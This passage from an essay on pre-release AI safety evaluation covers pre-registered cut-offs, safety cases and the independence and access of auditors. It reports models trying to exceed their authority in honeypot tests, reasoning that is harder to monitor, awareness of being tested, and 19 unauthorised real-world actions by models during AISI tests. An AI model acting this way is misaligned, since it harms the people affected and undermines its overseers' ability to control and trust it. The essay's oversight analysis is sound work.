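To find out why the results differ, the testers could change one feature at a time. They might begin the honeypot test with a long history of failure, or plant a vulnerable service in AISI's scenarios. Before doing so, they should write down which results would justify lifting the precautions. If the cause remains unclear, the precautions should stay. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation, partly because such output sometimes appears in real use too.

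OpenAI knew about AISI's earlier results when it released Astra, and reported them in its system card. It released the model with extra monitoring, which is a reasonable response if the monitoring works. But in the seven-point safety overview it published the same day, OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and didn't mention AISI's findings. Someone who read only the overview wouldn't know that an outside tester had found the opposite on one serious kind of behaviour.

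### Writing down the rule before the results

A developer should record the cut-off for each test, the version it will use and the number of runs before it sees any results. Otherwise it can make all three choices in favour of release without noticing.

The number of runs is the easiest to forget. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the cut-off, so it has a 50% chance of clearing. If the team checks the results halfway through and stops if the model is clearing by then, the chance rises to 62.5%. Stopping early can still be sensible, and AISI has published a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. But the team must choose the stopping rule in advance, and the rule must not depend on which side of the cut-off the model is on.

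Some developers may want to keep cut-offs secret so that nobody can train a model to land just below them. They can still commit in advance by writing the cut-offs in a file and publishing its *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. After the release, the developer publishes the file and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The file also needs to contain a long random string, because there are only about a hundred plausible whole-number cut-offs and an outsider could otherwise try them all. A simpler option is to give the file to an auditor in advance.

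Versions matter because figures change even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI has given at least three rates for Sol's attacks in the honeypot test: 56% when it announced its Critical finding on 1 September, 55.4% in the system card, and 48% elsewhere. Each may be correct for one version or sample, but under a rule with a cut-off of 50%, the 48% figure would give a different result from the other two. According to the system card, its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. The card's public change log records, for example, that OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. A record of the release decision should have the same kind of log.

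Outside testers need to follow these rules too. AISI sorted the steps of Astra's attacks into stages after seeing them. This is natural in a first study of a new behaviour, but the next study should use the same stages.

The record should include every result, including those from reruns and abandoned tests, and identify the pivotal test if there is one. It should also describe what happens when a test saturates. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart. At that pace, a developer that needs five months to build a replacement test has to start two releases before the old one saturates. If the replacement isn't ready, the developer should report that it can't rule the danger out.

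Developers already do parts of this. xAI published a numerical limit on dishonesty months before it released Grok 4.1. That is about as clear as an advance commitment can be, though the test was weak and the limit is no longer in place. Anthropic had cut-offs for its automated research tests before it assessed Opus 4.6. It published the scores and named the staff survey as the main basis for its finding, but the survey had no cut-off. OpenAI retires saturated tests and publishes some of its biology thresholds, but its system cards did not include the cut-offs in its three-test hacking rule. A company that combined the best practices of all three would have a much better record than any of them.

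### Finding the weakest premise

A *safety case* explains why a developer thinks a release is safe, which a list of scores doesn't do. AISI uses the term for a reasoned argument that a system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or in use. The argument breaks the conclusion into premises and gives the evidence for each, so a critic can dispute one premise without disputing the whole report.

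Suppose a safety case needs three premises to be true, and reviewers estimate the chances that they are false at 2%, 3% and 25%. The probability that all three are true is between 70% and 75%, however they are related. Removing all doubt about the first two would raise that probability by at most 5 percentage points. Halving the doubt about the third would raise it by at least 7.5 points, and by about 12 if the three are independent. The developer should therefore say which premise is weakest and spend its remaining time on that one, though evidence for the others will often be easier to collect.

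For Astra, a short version might be that the model rarely tries to exceed its authority, that safeguards and monitors catch most of the attempts it does make, and that nobody can get the model without those safeguards. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's system card. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which shows how much depends on the first premise. OpenAI wrote that it was still confident in releasing Astra because its tests showed that the model respected restrictions better than Sol did.

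That makes the first premise the most important and, given AISI's results, probably the weakest. Consistent with this, OpenAI warns that the zero in the honeypot test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. A safety case would put that warning next to the conclusion that depends on it.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case, since it argues from evidence to a conclusion about risk. METR, an outside organization, identified the weak steps in the separate argument about automated research. A developer could look for weak steps itself by asking a team to write the best case against release, then publishing it alongside the safety case.

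### Outside checks promised and required

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such *embedded evaluators* could see things that never appear in a system card, such as a test that someone abandoned after an unwelcome first result. But they would have to stay independent while working every day with the people they are checking.

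On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that includes an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that stopped cooperating would face embarrassment but not a fine.

State law can go further than a promise. Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. But an audit requirement doesn't by itself determine who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may see, and registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

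Governments also test models themselves, usually by agreement with the developer. The Zero Energy results came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Results published after a release can still improve safeguards and warn other organisations, but readers can't use them to judge the model beforehand.

### Who pays, who sees and who publishes

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep its client happy, even if nobody mentions it. It may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh, and nobody may ever find out if its report is too lenient. A regulator or an independent body could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund that all developers contribute to. Fixed, non-renewable terms would help too, since the auditor would have no future contract to protect. But few people can test frontier models, and many of them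 have worked for a developer or hope to.

Access limits what even a fully independent tester can conclude. AISI had good access to Astra, including its complete reasoning and a version without hacking safeguards. Apollo Research had only three days with the model and couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI couldn't verify that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified serious jailbreaks.

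A tester therefore needs both a version of the model without safeguards, to measure what it can do, and the exact product that customers will get. The tester also needs the same access to the previous model, and time to repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

Greater access makes testers' mistakes more serious. In July, while AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, models acted against real people and organisations. Axios counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had given the models internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible cause. AISI has published an account of the incident and tightened its security, and it is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

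The developer may also control publication. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of its risk report, though it removed nothing. Even when developers don't use this power, it makes it harder to know what the absence of a published report means. Suppose auditors find a serious problem in 20 of 100 audits, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Ten of the 90 published reports then describe a serious problem, so the rate appears to be about 11% instead of 20%.

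Security can justify removing details from a report, such as a working attack, but not the finding itself. One safeguard is to announce every audit when it begins, with its scope and the report's due date. In the same example, if eight of the 80 clean reports were also missing because of ordinary delays, a missing report would mean a 56% chance of a serious problem. Customers and regulators could then ask about that model, which they couldn't do without knowing about the audit.
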